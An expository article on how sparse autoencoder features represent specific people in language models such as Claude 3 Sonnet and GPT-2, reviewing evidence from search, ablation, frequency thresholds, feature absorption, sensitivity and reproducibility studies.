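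Templeton and colleagues say that the person features are active on people's names, on descriptions of them and on relevant historical context. Two of the excerpts fit this especially well because they contain no name. In one, the writer remembers watching "her" enter Downing Street. In the other, someone discusses "her disappearance" during an attempt to fly around the world in 1937. However, each excerpt is only about a hundred characters long, so the name may come just before it, and attention layers could have carried the name forward to "her". In that case, the excerpts would still rule out a feature that is active only on the name token, but they would not show that Sonnet can identify Earhart from a description. Showing that would require a whole passage that never names her.

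The excerpt that gives only Franklin's surname is about the type of DNA she chose to study, so it shows the feature active on "Franklin" in the right context. The study doesn't report a test on passages about other Franklins, and researchers outside Anthropic can't run one because Sonnet is proprietary.

Nearly all the excerpts are by other people writing about the six people. The exception is a forum comment that introduces a first-person quotation from Feynman and gives the start of it. We still can't tell from it whether the feature responds to Feynman's writing, because his name comes immediately before the quotation.

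In its summary for general readers, Anthropic uses Franklin as its example of a person feature. It says that features for people, cities and other entities respond to images and to names or descriptions in many languages. The paper demonstrates this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to a picture of the bridge and was the most active feature on average when Sonnet read the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. For the six people, the paper shows only English text. The Franklin feature may well respond to her photograph or to her name in Japanese, but the published examples don't show this.

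A list of the strongest examples is also a poor guide to what else activates a feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of online notes responding to the paper, objects to naming features after such examples. It argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" creates a false sense of security, because most text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The same could be true of the person features. Templeton and colleagues scored the specificity of four features in detail, none of which was for a person.

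High label scores would not have shown that a feature affects the model's behavior either. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that these scores can be about as high for models with random weights as for trained models. To test for an effect, researchers have to change the feature and see what happens.

### Searching for a particular person

Nobody can read through millions of features, so the team needed ways to look for a particular one. The simplest is to write a sentence about the person and see which features are most active. For their survey of how many cities, chemical elements and other concepts had a feature, they turned this into a fixed procedure:

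1. Run a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through Sonnet.
2. Take the five most active features on the last token, where the model has read the whole name.
3. Have Sonnet describe each feature from the texts that activate it.
4. Have a person judge whether any of the descriptions picks out Feynman specifically.

The last step requires some judgment. A description that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while one that said "especially" Feynman barely did. The result therefore depends partly on how Sonnet words the description.

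The most active features are often not the ones a researcher wants. On the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the one for that bridge, but the next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A person's name could also activate features for the surname, the profession and the end of a name.

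Using several prompts removes many of these. The researchers kept only features that were active on every sentence about the concept and inactive on a set of contrasting sentences. They sometimes had Claude write the sentences. To find a feature for Feynman, one might use sentences about his lectures, his childhood and his part in the Challenger inquiry, and contrasting sentences about the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. A general feature for physicists would be excluded because it would be active on both sets. A feature for physics lectures would also be excluded, because it would be inactive on the sentence about his childhood.

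The filter can be too strict. If the dictionary has split Feynman into one feature for his physics and another for his life, neither will be active on every sentence, and the search will find nothing. The filter would also reject a true Feynman feature that is weakly active on Gell-Mann.

The contrasting examples were especially important for images, because some features were strongly active on all sorts of pictures. The team used a photograph of Taylor Swift to filter these out when searching for features that responded to a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the bridge feature then ranked first.

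The researchers also searched by starting from a known feature and looking at the features whose directions were closest to it. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Anthropic also mentions one for Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. Newsom is associated with the bridge but doesn't resemble it, so closeness evidently reflects association as well as similarity. A search around the Franklin feature might find features for her colleagues or for X-ray equipment.

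This method can also help find the parts of a concept that a larger dictionary has split. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponded to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. If the Franklin feature split in the same way, looking near its original direction would be a natural way to find the parts.

All these methods find features by what activates them or where they point. Attribution instead estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's choice of next word. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers pick two possible tokens and calculate how the difference between their logits would change with a tiny change to the activation. This gives a list of numbers called the gradient, g. The attribution of a feature with strength f and direction d is then

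attribution = f × (g · d)

Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 and g · d is 0.5. Its attribution is 2, so removing it should reduce the first token's lead over the second by about 2. If the lead was 2 to begin with, the first token was about 7.4 times as likely as the second, and removing the feature should make them about equally likely.

Attribution is only an estimate because it assumes that a feature's effect is proportional to the size of the change. Ablation checks the estimate by setting the feature to zero on one token and rerunning the rest of the model. The team's method for changing features preserves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so ablating a feature only subtracts f × d from the activation.

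Ablation is slow because it needs a separate run for every active feature on every token. For a prompt of 13 tokens with 300 active features each, that would be 3,900 runs. Attribution covers all of these features with a single gradient calculation, so the researchers often used it to decide which ones to ablate.

### Kobe Bryant and the capital of California

The study's only detailed test of how Sonnet uses a person feature involves the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The researchers gave Sonnet the unfinished sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly completes with "Sacramento". The sentence doesn't mention California, Los Angeles or Bryant's team, the Lakers, so Sonnet has to connect Bryant to the state itself.

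Of the incorrect capitals that are a single token, Sonnet gave Albany, the capital of New York, the highest probability. The researchers ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed Sacramento's lead over Albany. The five features with the largest effects all came from the 1M dictionary.

| Feature | What its strongest examples contain |
|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant | News about his work ethic and his interest in Silicon Valley |
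| California | Text about the state, especially just after its name |
| Capitals | Questions and statements about capital cities |
| Los Angeles | Local telephone numbers, web addresses and a headline about traffic |
| Los Angeles Lakers | The team's fans, players and results |

The Bryant feature shows how much ablation can add to a list of examples. Ablating it had a larger effect than ablating any other feature on whether Sonnet answered a question about where Bryant played. Yet most of its printed excerpts are technology news and discussion, including a headline about Bryant wanting to become a "tech bro", and none mentions the Lakers or California. From the excerpts alone, a reader could easily take it for a feature about celebrities who invest in start-ups.

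The useful features were also hard to spot from their activity. Across the prompt, the Lakers feature was the 70th most active, the California feature was 97th and the Los Angeles feature was 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attributions.

The appendix makes the same comparison for all active features on this prompt and on another about a man named John who wants to be alone. The correlation with the ablation effect was about 0.81 for attribution and only 0.12 for activity. On these two prompts, how strongly a feature was active was a very poor guide to its importance. A search that looks only at the most active features could therefore find the right person but miss most of what the model uses to answer a question about them.

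Templeton and colleagues checked whether the features for Bryant, California and Los Angeles mattered only because they are all related to the subject of the sentence. They changed the question to ask for the biggest rival of the team Bryant played for. The answer starts with "Boston", for the Boston Celtics. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the two largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features had little effect this time, as expected, because the answer no longer depends on the state.

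This is better evidence than the study offers for the other six people. It shows that Sonnet uses the Bryant feature to answer two different questions about Bryant, and that the other features matter only when they are relevant to the question. But it doesn't show how specific the Bryant feature is. The feature might also be active on other Lakers players, and ablating it might make Sonnet's answers about them worse too. The experiment didn't include another player for comparison, whereas Yona and colleagues compared Obama with Trump.

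The order of the steps is also uncertain. All five features come from the same layer, and the researchers measured only the effect of each one on the final answer. These results don't establish that Sonnet reasons in a chain from Bryant to the Lakers, then to Los Angeles, California and finally Sacramento. Sonnet might go through every step, or it might connect Bryant directly with California and also happen to represent his team.

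In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later studied a similar question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the team could see and manipulate an intermediate step in which the model represents Texas. This makes a similar step more plausible for Bryant, although the Haiku question started from a city rather than a person.

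Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they compared Sacramento with a different wrong answer, they sometimes found features broadly related to trivia questions or places. They suspect that these features lead the model to name a city rather than complete the sentence with something true but useless, such as that the capital is the capital of the state where Bryant played.

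On some other prompts, the important features mostly represented the words of the question or the coming answer, with no interesting intermediate steps. The researchers think most of the computation in those cases happens before or after the middle layer. The Bryant result therefore shows that a person feature can serve as an intermediate step in answering a question, but not how often this happens.

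### No steering of a person feature

Researchers use ablation to see what happens when a feature is missing and steering to see what happens when it is turned up. Templeton and colleagues steered many features, but neither the main text nor the appendices report steering any feature for a person, whether Bryant, Feynman, Thatcher, Lincoln, Earhart, Einstein or Franklin.

The features they did steer include ones for code errors, scam emails, secrecy, flattery and the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering another feature, connected with assistants in dialogue, changed how Sonnet described itself. An appendix compares seven steered features with directions calculated from a few example sentences. The seven features are for gender bias, agreement, secrecy, flattery, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine.

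Another appendix lists dozens of features that might matter for safety. The only one labelled with the name of a living politician is for expressions of support for Donald Trump and his movement. Since this feature is for an attitude towards Trump, turning it up would be a different experiment from turning up a feature for Trump himself. The paper gives no steering result for it.

One steering experiment produced a real person's name by accident. When the researchers raised the code error feature to three times its highest normal value, Sonnet responded to a correct program with an invented error message that contained the name. The researchers removed it before publication.

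Anthropic concludes from the steering results that features shape the model's behavior and are likely to be a faithful part of how it represents the world. For real people, the direct support for this is the Bryant ablation, which concerns Sonnet's knowledge about Bryant. Sonnet answered as itself throughout. If someone turned up the Franklin feature, Sonnet might bring her into every answer, or it might claim to be her, as it claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when the team turned up the bridge's feature. The published experiments don't show which would happen.

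## Which people get a feature of their own?

The people in Anthropic's examples are all famous. Claude 3 Sonnet can also answer questions about many people who are much less well known, and most of them probably don't have a feature in any of the three dictionaries.

Templeton and colleagues used a completeness test to measure how much the dictionaries cover. For each concept, a person checked the labels of the five features most active on the concept's name. A label for part of the concept was enough, so a feature for Feynman's lectures would have counted as a feature for Feynman.

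The test can miss a feature that ranks sixth or has a poor label. It can also wrongly count a feature whose label names Feynman but which is just as active on other physicists. But the gaps are too large for a few such errors to explain. Even in the 34M dictionary, only about 60% of London's 32 boroughs had a feature. Sonnet can list all of them, and in many areas it can name tens of streets. The team thinks its dictionaries probably have orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet does, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

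### The frequency threshold

The researchers ran the test on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements that appeared frequently in this text almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or never did not.

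The same rule held for all three dictionaries. A concept had an even chance of a feature when its frequency was slightly below

1 / (number of alive features)

| Dictionary | Alive features | Frequency for an even chance | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 1,000 |
| 4M | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
| 34M | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 83 |

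The chance of having a feature rises gradually with frequency, without a sharp cutoff. It follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly the same for each dictionary once the frequencies are scaled by that dictionary's number of alive features.

Suppose a minor chemist comes up once in every 100 million tokens of text. She is about eight times too rare to have an even chance of getting her own feature in the 34M dictionary, and a hundred times too rare in the 1M dictionary. By the same rule, she would need a dictionary with about 100 million alive features. If 65% of the features died, as in the 34M dictionary, it would need about 290 million features in total.

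The compute needed to train an SAE grows faster than the size of its dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute grows with both the data and the number of features, so a dictionary about eight times as large would need roughly 70 times the compute.

Even if the chemist did get a feature, researchers might count it as dead, because she has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in their usual sample of 10 million tokens.

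### Why common concepts come first

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains the effect of frequency with a simple model in which each concept is either present or absent. When a concept is present, the loss is 1 if the SAE has no feature for it and a smaller number, λ, if it has one. A feature for a concept with frequency p therefore reduces the average loss by p(1 − λ). A feature for a concept that occurs once in a million tokens reduces the loss a hundred times as much as one for the minor chemist, so an SAE with N features has the lowest loss when it covers the N most common concepts.

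Zipf's law may explain why the threshold is so close to one over the number of features. Under this law, the nth most common item has a frequency of roughly c/n, for some constant c. The rarest concept that N features can cover then has a frequency of roughly c/N, which would match the results for Sonnet if c were slightly below 1. Templeton and colleagues mention the connection with Zipf's law only as speculation.

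In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that a well-trained SAE is certain to find any concept that is common enough, assuming a version of the linear representation hypothesis and some further conditions. The concept's frequency has to exceed a constant times the combined frequency of all the concepts that don't fit in the dictionary, and few obscure people would meet that threshold. In simulations, though, SAEs found many more concepts than the proof guarantees.

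The effect also occurs outside language. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE for a vision model had no feature for purple underparts in bird photographs, and attributes this to how few of the photographs show them.

### From elements to people

Nobody has measured the threshold for people, so applying it to them is an inference. The survey deliberately used concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings, but the search for "lead" still found the verb too. A search for "Franklin" would count Benjamin Franklin and several towns, while a search for "Rosalind Franklin" would miss sentences that call her only "Franklin" or "she". Person features are also active on descriptions and historical context, so the relevant frequency could be well above that of the name.

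It is also unclear whether a person's feature depends on how often they appear in the language model's training data or in the SAE's. The survey can't separate the two because its SAEs were trained on text so similar to Sonnet's. If the SAE's data matters, researchers could choose text that favours the people they want to study. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized SAEs of this kind for rare concepts in a particular field. An SAE trained on text about the history of chemistry might find a feature for the minor chemist with far fewer than 100 million features, provided that the language model represents her at all.

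Peng and colleagues offer some evidence that an SAE's features depend on the text used to train it. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five different collections of text and compared the SAEs in pairs. Between 26% and 59% of the features in one SAE had a close match in the other, and a feature was more likely to have a match if it was common in both collections. Almost any large sample of text may therefore be enough to produce a feature for a well-known person, but an obscure person may get one only from certain samples.

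### People without a feature

An SAE that has no feature for a person may still represent them through a combination of broader features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Each feature is also active on other cities, but only New York City activates both.

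If a dictionary had no feature for Rosalind Franklin, it might represent her with features for X-ray crystallography, British women scientists and the surname Franklin. Such combinations can cover a huge number of people. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five features from a set of 1,000, although most would describe nobody.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, show what such a combination could look like for Albert Einstein. They started with an SAE for GPT-2 that had 49,152 features, including one for Einstein. They then trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of those features instead of on activations. It had to rebuild each direction from a few of its own 2,304 features. It rebuilt the Einstein direction from features for:

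- science and scientists
- famous people
- space and astronomy
- German
- electricity
- words starting with a capital E

The meta-SAE's features closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. A small SAE with no Einstein feature could therefore represent him much as the meta-SAE does.

But the list doesn't fully specify Einstein. Across all the features, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the remaining 45% could contain much of what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the original feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so the task was much easier than telling Einstein from Heisenberg.

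Representing a person by a combination of features also makes experiments harder. If a researcher sets the X-ray crystallography feature to zero to see how Sonnet's answers about Franklin change, its answers about Dorothy Hodgkin, another crystallographer, may change too. And two obscure chemists with the same nationality, field and period may activate the same features. Their representations could then differ only in how strongly those features activate or in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

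### Famous people may get several features

Larger dictionaries can split a very common concept into several features, as they split San Francisco into two and then eleven. Templeton and colleagues don't report a split like this for a person, but a name as common as Einstein's seems a likely candidate. One feature might cover relativity, another his life and a third the quotations attributed to him.

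If so, the people with exactly one feature would tend to be moderately famous, though how famous would depend on the dictionary's size. A larger dictionary would add features for less famous people and split the features for the most famous people further. The completeness test wouldn't show this, because it counts a feature for part of a concept as a success.

San Francisco is probably not typical, though. The larger dictionaries also included rarer concepts. For example, the 4M and 34M dictionaries had a group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, with no counterpart in the 1M dictionary. There would have been little room for new concepts if every feature had split the way San Francisco's did. Between the smallest dictionary and the largest, its features increased elevenfold, while the number of alive features increased about twelvefold. At that rate, the split features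 would have taken up more than 11 million of the 12 million alive features.

Leask and colleagues found the same mixture in GPT-2 by moving features from one SAE into another. A feature from a larger SAE carries new information if adding it to a smaller one improves the reconstructions, and repeats information the smaller SAE already had if it makes them worse. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in an SAE with 768. Adding these usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so much of the larger one's extra space was used for new information.

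They also found the reverse of splitting, in which several features from a smaller SAE merge into one in a larger SAE. For example, a larger SAE can represent a blue square with one feature instead of separate ones for the colour and the shape, which reduces the sparsity penalty just as a joint feature for Watson and Crick would. Similarly, an SAE might learn an Einstein feature because activating it adds less to the penalty than activating "scientist", "German" and "famous person" together, even if the language model represents him as exactly that combination.

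Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the feature directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. Some general features also became less complete as the SAEs grew and then recovered. For example, a feature for words that begin with "a" came to miss many words that features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered instead, but it became more complete again in the largest SAEs.

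This dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per text as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come partly from too strict a limit on active features. In one of the largest SAEs, they found a feature for the saxophonist John Coltrane beneath a feature for jazz, which was beneath one for music. A person feature can evidently coexist with the general features that also apply to that person. These experiments used whole texts, so the results may not carry over to single-token activations in a chat model.

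*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains why people are difficult for SAEs. An SAE learns two features reliably if switching one off doesn't change the possible strengths of the other. A person and their profession don't meet this condition. For example, a text that doesn't involve a scientist can't be about Franklin.

### Features spent on curved concepts

A large dictionary might also cover fewer people than its size suggests because some concepts are not single directions. Weekdays, for example, can lie on a circle, which needs only two dimensions, but an SAE can use many features for it, each active on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. Adding another feature for a common circle could therefore reduce the loss more than adding a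 first feature for a rarely mentioned chemist.

In their model, concept number i has frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ features, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains when it is present. Training then has to divide N features among the concepts so as to minimize

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Only the first feature for an ordinary concept reduces the loss, while the loss for a curved concept (a feature manifold) may keep falling in proportion to n^(−β) as the number of features for that concept, n, grows. Another assumption of the model is that the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so frequencies fall more steeply when α is larger.

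If all concepts are curved, the number of concepts covered grows in proportion to N when β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) when β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was curved and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts because nearly all the other features went to that one curve.

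The frequency rule for Sonnet doesn't show whether this happens in practice. In the model, the frequency of the rarest concept covered falls as N^(−(1+α)) when tiling is harmless and as N^(−(1+β)) when it isn't. The thresholds for Sonnet fell roughly as 1/N, which fits the harmless case if α is close to zero, as Zipf's law would imply, but fits the harmful case equally well if β is close to zero.

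Michaud and colleagues leave the question open, but they give a good reason to doubt that tiling is a serious problem. A model can represent a day strongly or weakly, so its activations probably form a thick ring instead of a thin circle. When the researchers varied the strength this way, their SAEs stopped improving after about two features per dimension, or four for a circle.

The researchers also looked for tiling in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Features that tile a curve finely should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours, but very few features did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they checked further, those neighbours were all dead.

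More recent work suggests that some tiling does occur. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as years, days and colours. For years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit, which were active on every tenth year. The SAEs spread each curve over more features than its dimensions required, and many of the features overlapped. But the researchers did not measure how many rarer concepts the SAEs missed as a result, so it is unclear whether a dictionary loses many person features to tiling or hardly any.

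## Does a feature labelled with a name really stand for that person?

Suppose a dictionary contains a feature labelled "Rosalind Franklin". If the label is right, it should also match the feature's activations on text that wasn't used to choose the label. There are several ways to check this.

| Test | How to run it for Franklin | What would count against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Read a random sample of text on which the feature is active | Most of it has nothing to do with her |
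| Sensitivity | Run new passages about her through the model | The feature is often inactive |
| Effect | Ablate the feature and ask the model about her | Its answers stay the same, or its answers about other chemists change too |
| Reproducibility | Train the SAE again from a different random start | No similar feature appears |
| Random control | Train an SAE on a model with random weights | An equally good "Franklin" feature appears |

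Researchers can also test a feature's effect by amplifying it (steering) instead of ablating it. The Kobe Bryant ablation is the only such test with published results for the people in Anthropic's examples, so most of the evidence comes from features for other things.

### Specificity, and the trouble with weak activations

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the specificity of the Golden Gate Bridge feature by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text behind roughly 1,000 activations fitted the feature's description. The strongest activations all came from text that fitted well. Weaker activations got lower ratings, and their text included other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and unrelated monuments.

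The researchers offer several explanations for weak activity. Sonnet might use the strength of a feature to represent its confidence that the concept is present. The feature might be strongest for the bridge itself and weaker for related ideas. The SAE might have separated the concepts badly, the directions might interfere with one another, or the description might be slightly wrong. For a person feature, it matters which explanation is right, because weak activity on a passage about Maurice Wilkins could mean that Sonnet connects the passage with Franklin, or just that the two directions overlap.

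*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from Anthropic's graph that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also argues that if a company shut down an AI whenever its code error feature became active, there would be far too many false alarms, and that raising the threshold would let some real errors through.

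Templeton and colleagues had already given a partial answer. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and they point out that the strongest ones affect what the model does the most. They also found that rounding weak activations down to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstructions much worse.

A reply to the online notes suggests weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose a Franklin feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with a strength of 10 on the 80 where the text is about her and 0.5 on the other 920. The label fits only 8% of the activations, but those account for 63% of the total strength (800 of 1,260). The weighted figure is more useful for judging how the feature affects the model's output. The 8% matters more to someone using the feature to find text about Franklin, who should set a threshold well above 0.5.

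### Sensitivity

Researchers usually test a feature's sensitivity on text that matches its description, so a poor result could come from a problem with either the feature or the description.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by not using a description. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. They tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

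Most features did well, but some with high interpretability scores did not. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretation, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were the problem, the researchers mixed 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature with genuine examples and unrelated texts, then asked people to rate them without telling them which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's genuine examples, compared with 83% of the genuine examples themselves.

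About 6% of well-labelled features therefore miss at least half of the text they should respond to. The figure for people could be quite different, because the study probably excluded nearly all person features. A feature had to be active at least 15 times in a sample of 2 million tokens, and a person's feature that is active once in a million tokens would be active only about twice in that sample. The researchers also dropped features that often stopped responding when they cut each example down to ten tokens on either side. This would tend to exclude a feature that is active on "she" long after the person was last named. Altogether, they dropped 79% of the features they sampled.

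Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. This is a problem for person features, since only a wide dictionary can hold many of them.

### How a "physicist" feature can miss Feynman

Absorption is one well-understood cause of poor sensitivity. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and showed that the sparsity penalty causes it whenever one concept implies another. Their examples are about spelling, but the same argument applies to Feynman, because any mention of him is also a mention of a physicist.

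Suppose a language model represents "physicist" as a unit vector p and everything specific to Feynman as a unit vector q, at right angles to p. A token about some other physicist has the activation p, and a token about Feynman has p + q. The natural dictionary has one feature for p and one for q. Both are active at strength 1 on a token about Feynman, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

A dictionary can lower the penalty by giving its Feynman feature the direction p + q, which has length √2. This feature alone reconstructs the whole activation, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The "physicist" feature must then be inactive on Feynman, or the reconstruction would contain p twice. This can be done with the encoder weights p − q, which give 1 on other physicists and 1 − 1 = 0 on Feynman.

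| | "Physicist" on other physicists | "Physicist" on Feynman | "Feynman" on Feynman | Penalty on Feynman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| With absorption | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the one with absorption. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a simulation with four made-up features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one occurred only together with another, the SAE merged their directions, and its version of the more general feature did not activate when the specific one was present.

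They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. One Gemma Scope feature seemed to respond to words that start with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a feature for that specific word was active instead. To test whether the "short" feature had taken over the first-letter information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled activations. The "short" feature's component along the probe's direction was only a fifth as large as the main S feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to spell the word. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the feature's component along the probe's direction.

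Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated.

A famous person's feature can absorb a more general feature or be partly absorbed by a more specific one. If the Feynman feature has absorbed "physicist", ablating it removes the information that he was a physicist as well as whatever is specific to him. A larger dictionary might also have a feature for Feynman diagrams, and the Feynman feature could then fail to activate on his name in that phrase. Anyone who used the Feynman feature to count mentions of his name would miss those cases without knowing it.

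### Sixteen names in GPT-2

A feature can seem to match a name very well and still have little effect on the model's answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this with 16 first names in GPT-2 small. Every prompt had the same form as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on activations from the end of 2,000 such prompts.

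Every name had at least one feature that was strongly active when that person received the object, with an average strength between 30 and 52. When the same person gave the object, the average was between 0 and 7. A "Mary" feature of this kind is therefore barely active in half of Mary's appearances. The SAE was also given only the point where GPT-2 is about to produce the name, so the feature may represent the next word, "Mary", rather than anyone called Mary.

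Ablating one of these features lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by 0.67 logits on average, and only in prompts where the feature's own name was the answer. The effect was modest. The lead started at about 3.8 logits, which makes the correct name about 43 times as likely as the other, and after the ablation it was still about 22 times as likely.

With 15 of the features ablated together, GPT-2 still rated the correct name as more likely in 98.4% of the prompts. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to get the answer. That is probably right, but this result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the 15 features were for names other than the correct one, and ablating those should make little difference.

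The most selective features tended to have the smallest effects. The feature for Sid was over 300 times as active when Sid was the recipient as when he was the giver, but ablating it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for Jane had a ratio of 19, and ablating it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across ten features, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of ablation was −0.56. With so few features, that could be chance, but the result doesn't support choosing features by how selective they look.

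When the wording was changed to sentences of the form "it was Tom who handed a drink to", the features remained nearly as active, but the average effect of ablating one dropped from 0.89 logits to 0.42. A feature can thus remain a reliable sign that a name is coming while having much less influence on whether the model produces it.

Munigety also tried eight common names that were not in the SAE's training prompts, and none had its own feature. Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate shared one feature, Lucy and Emma shared another, and Peter and Paul shared a third. GPT-2 handled all these names without difficulty, so whether a name had its own feature depended on the text used to train the SAE.

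Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue more generally that we can't learn what a feature does from the text that activates it. They calculate from the model's weights which next words each feature makes more likely. In the SAEs for two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features made a coherent group of words more likely, such as "trust", "distrust" and "trusted", though the exact share depends on the cutoffs. They also paired features of this kind with comparable features that had no coherent group. In both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the feature with a coherent group changed the score of its top word more than ablating the other feature did in at least 88% of pairs.

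In the Gemma models, these features were least common in the middle layers. A Rosalind Franklin feature halfway through a model could easily fail this test and still stand for her, because the fact that a passage is about her makes different words likely in different sentences. The feature might instead influence which earlier words the next attention layer reads from. But we couldn't learn that from the label "Rosalind Franklin" or from a list of passages about her.

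### Would another training run find the same feature?

An SAE begins training with random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired up the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

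More training runs helped only a little. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Some of these had excellent labels, such as a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, whose label scored 0.865 out of 1. A convincing label for a person therefore doesn't show that a second SAE would have the same feature. The features that activated least often were also the least likely to reappear, and most person features activate rarely.

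Overlap depends on the type of SAE, though. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the type Anthropic used for Claude 3 Sonnet, than between TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found that small ReLU dictionaries shared more than 90% of their features. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and even the smallest Sonnet dictionary is eight times as large as the largest in this comparison. It is therefore unclear whether a second training run would find the Franklin feature again.

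Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. On average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The average is higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, but the model and dictionary were different, and a match required only similar decoder directions.

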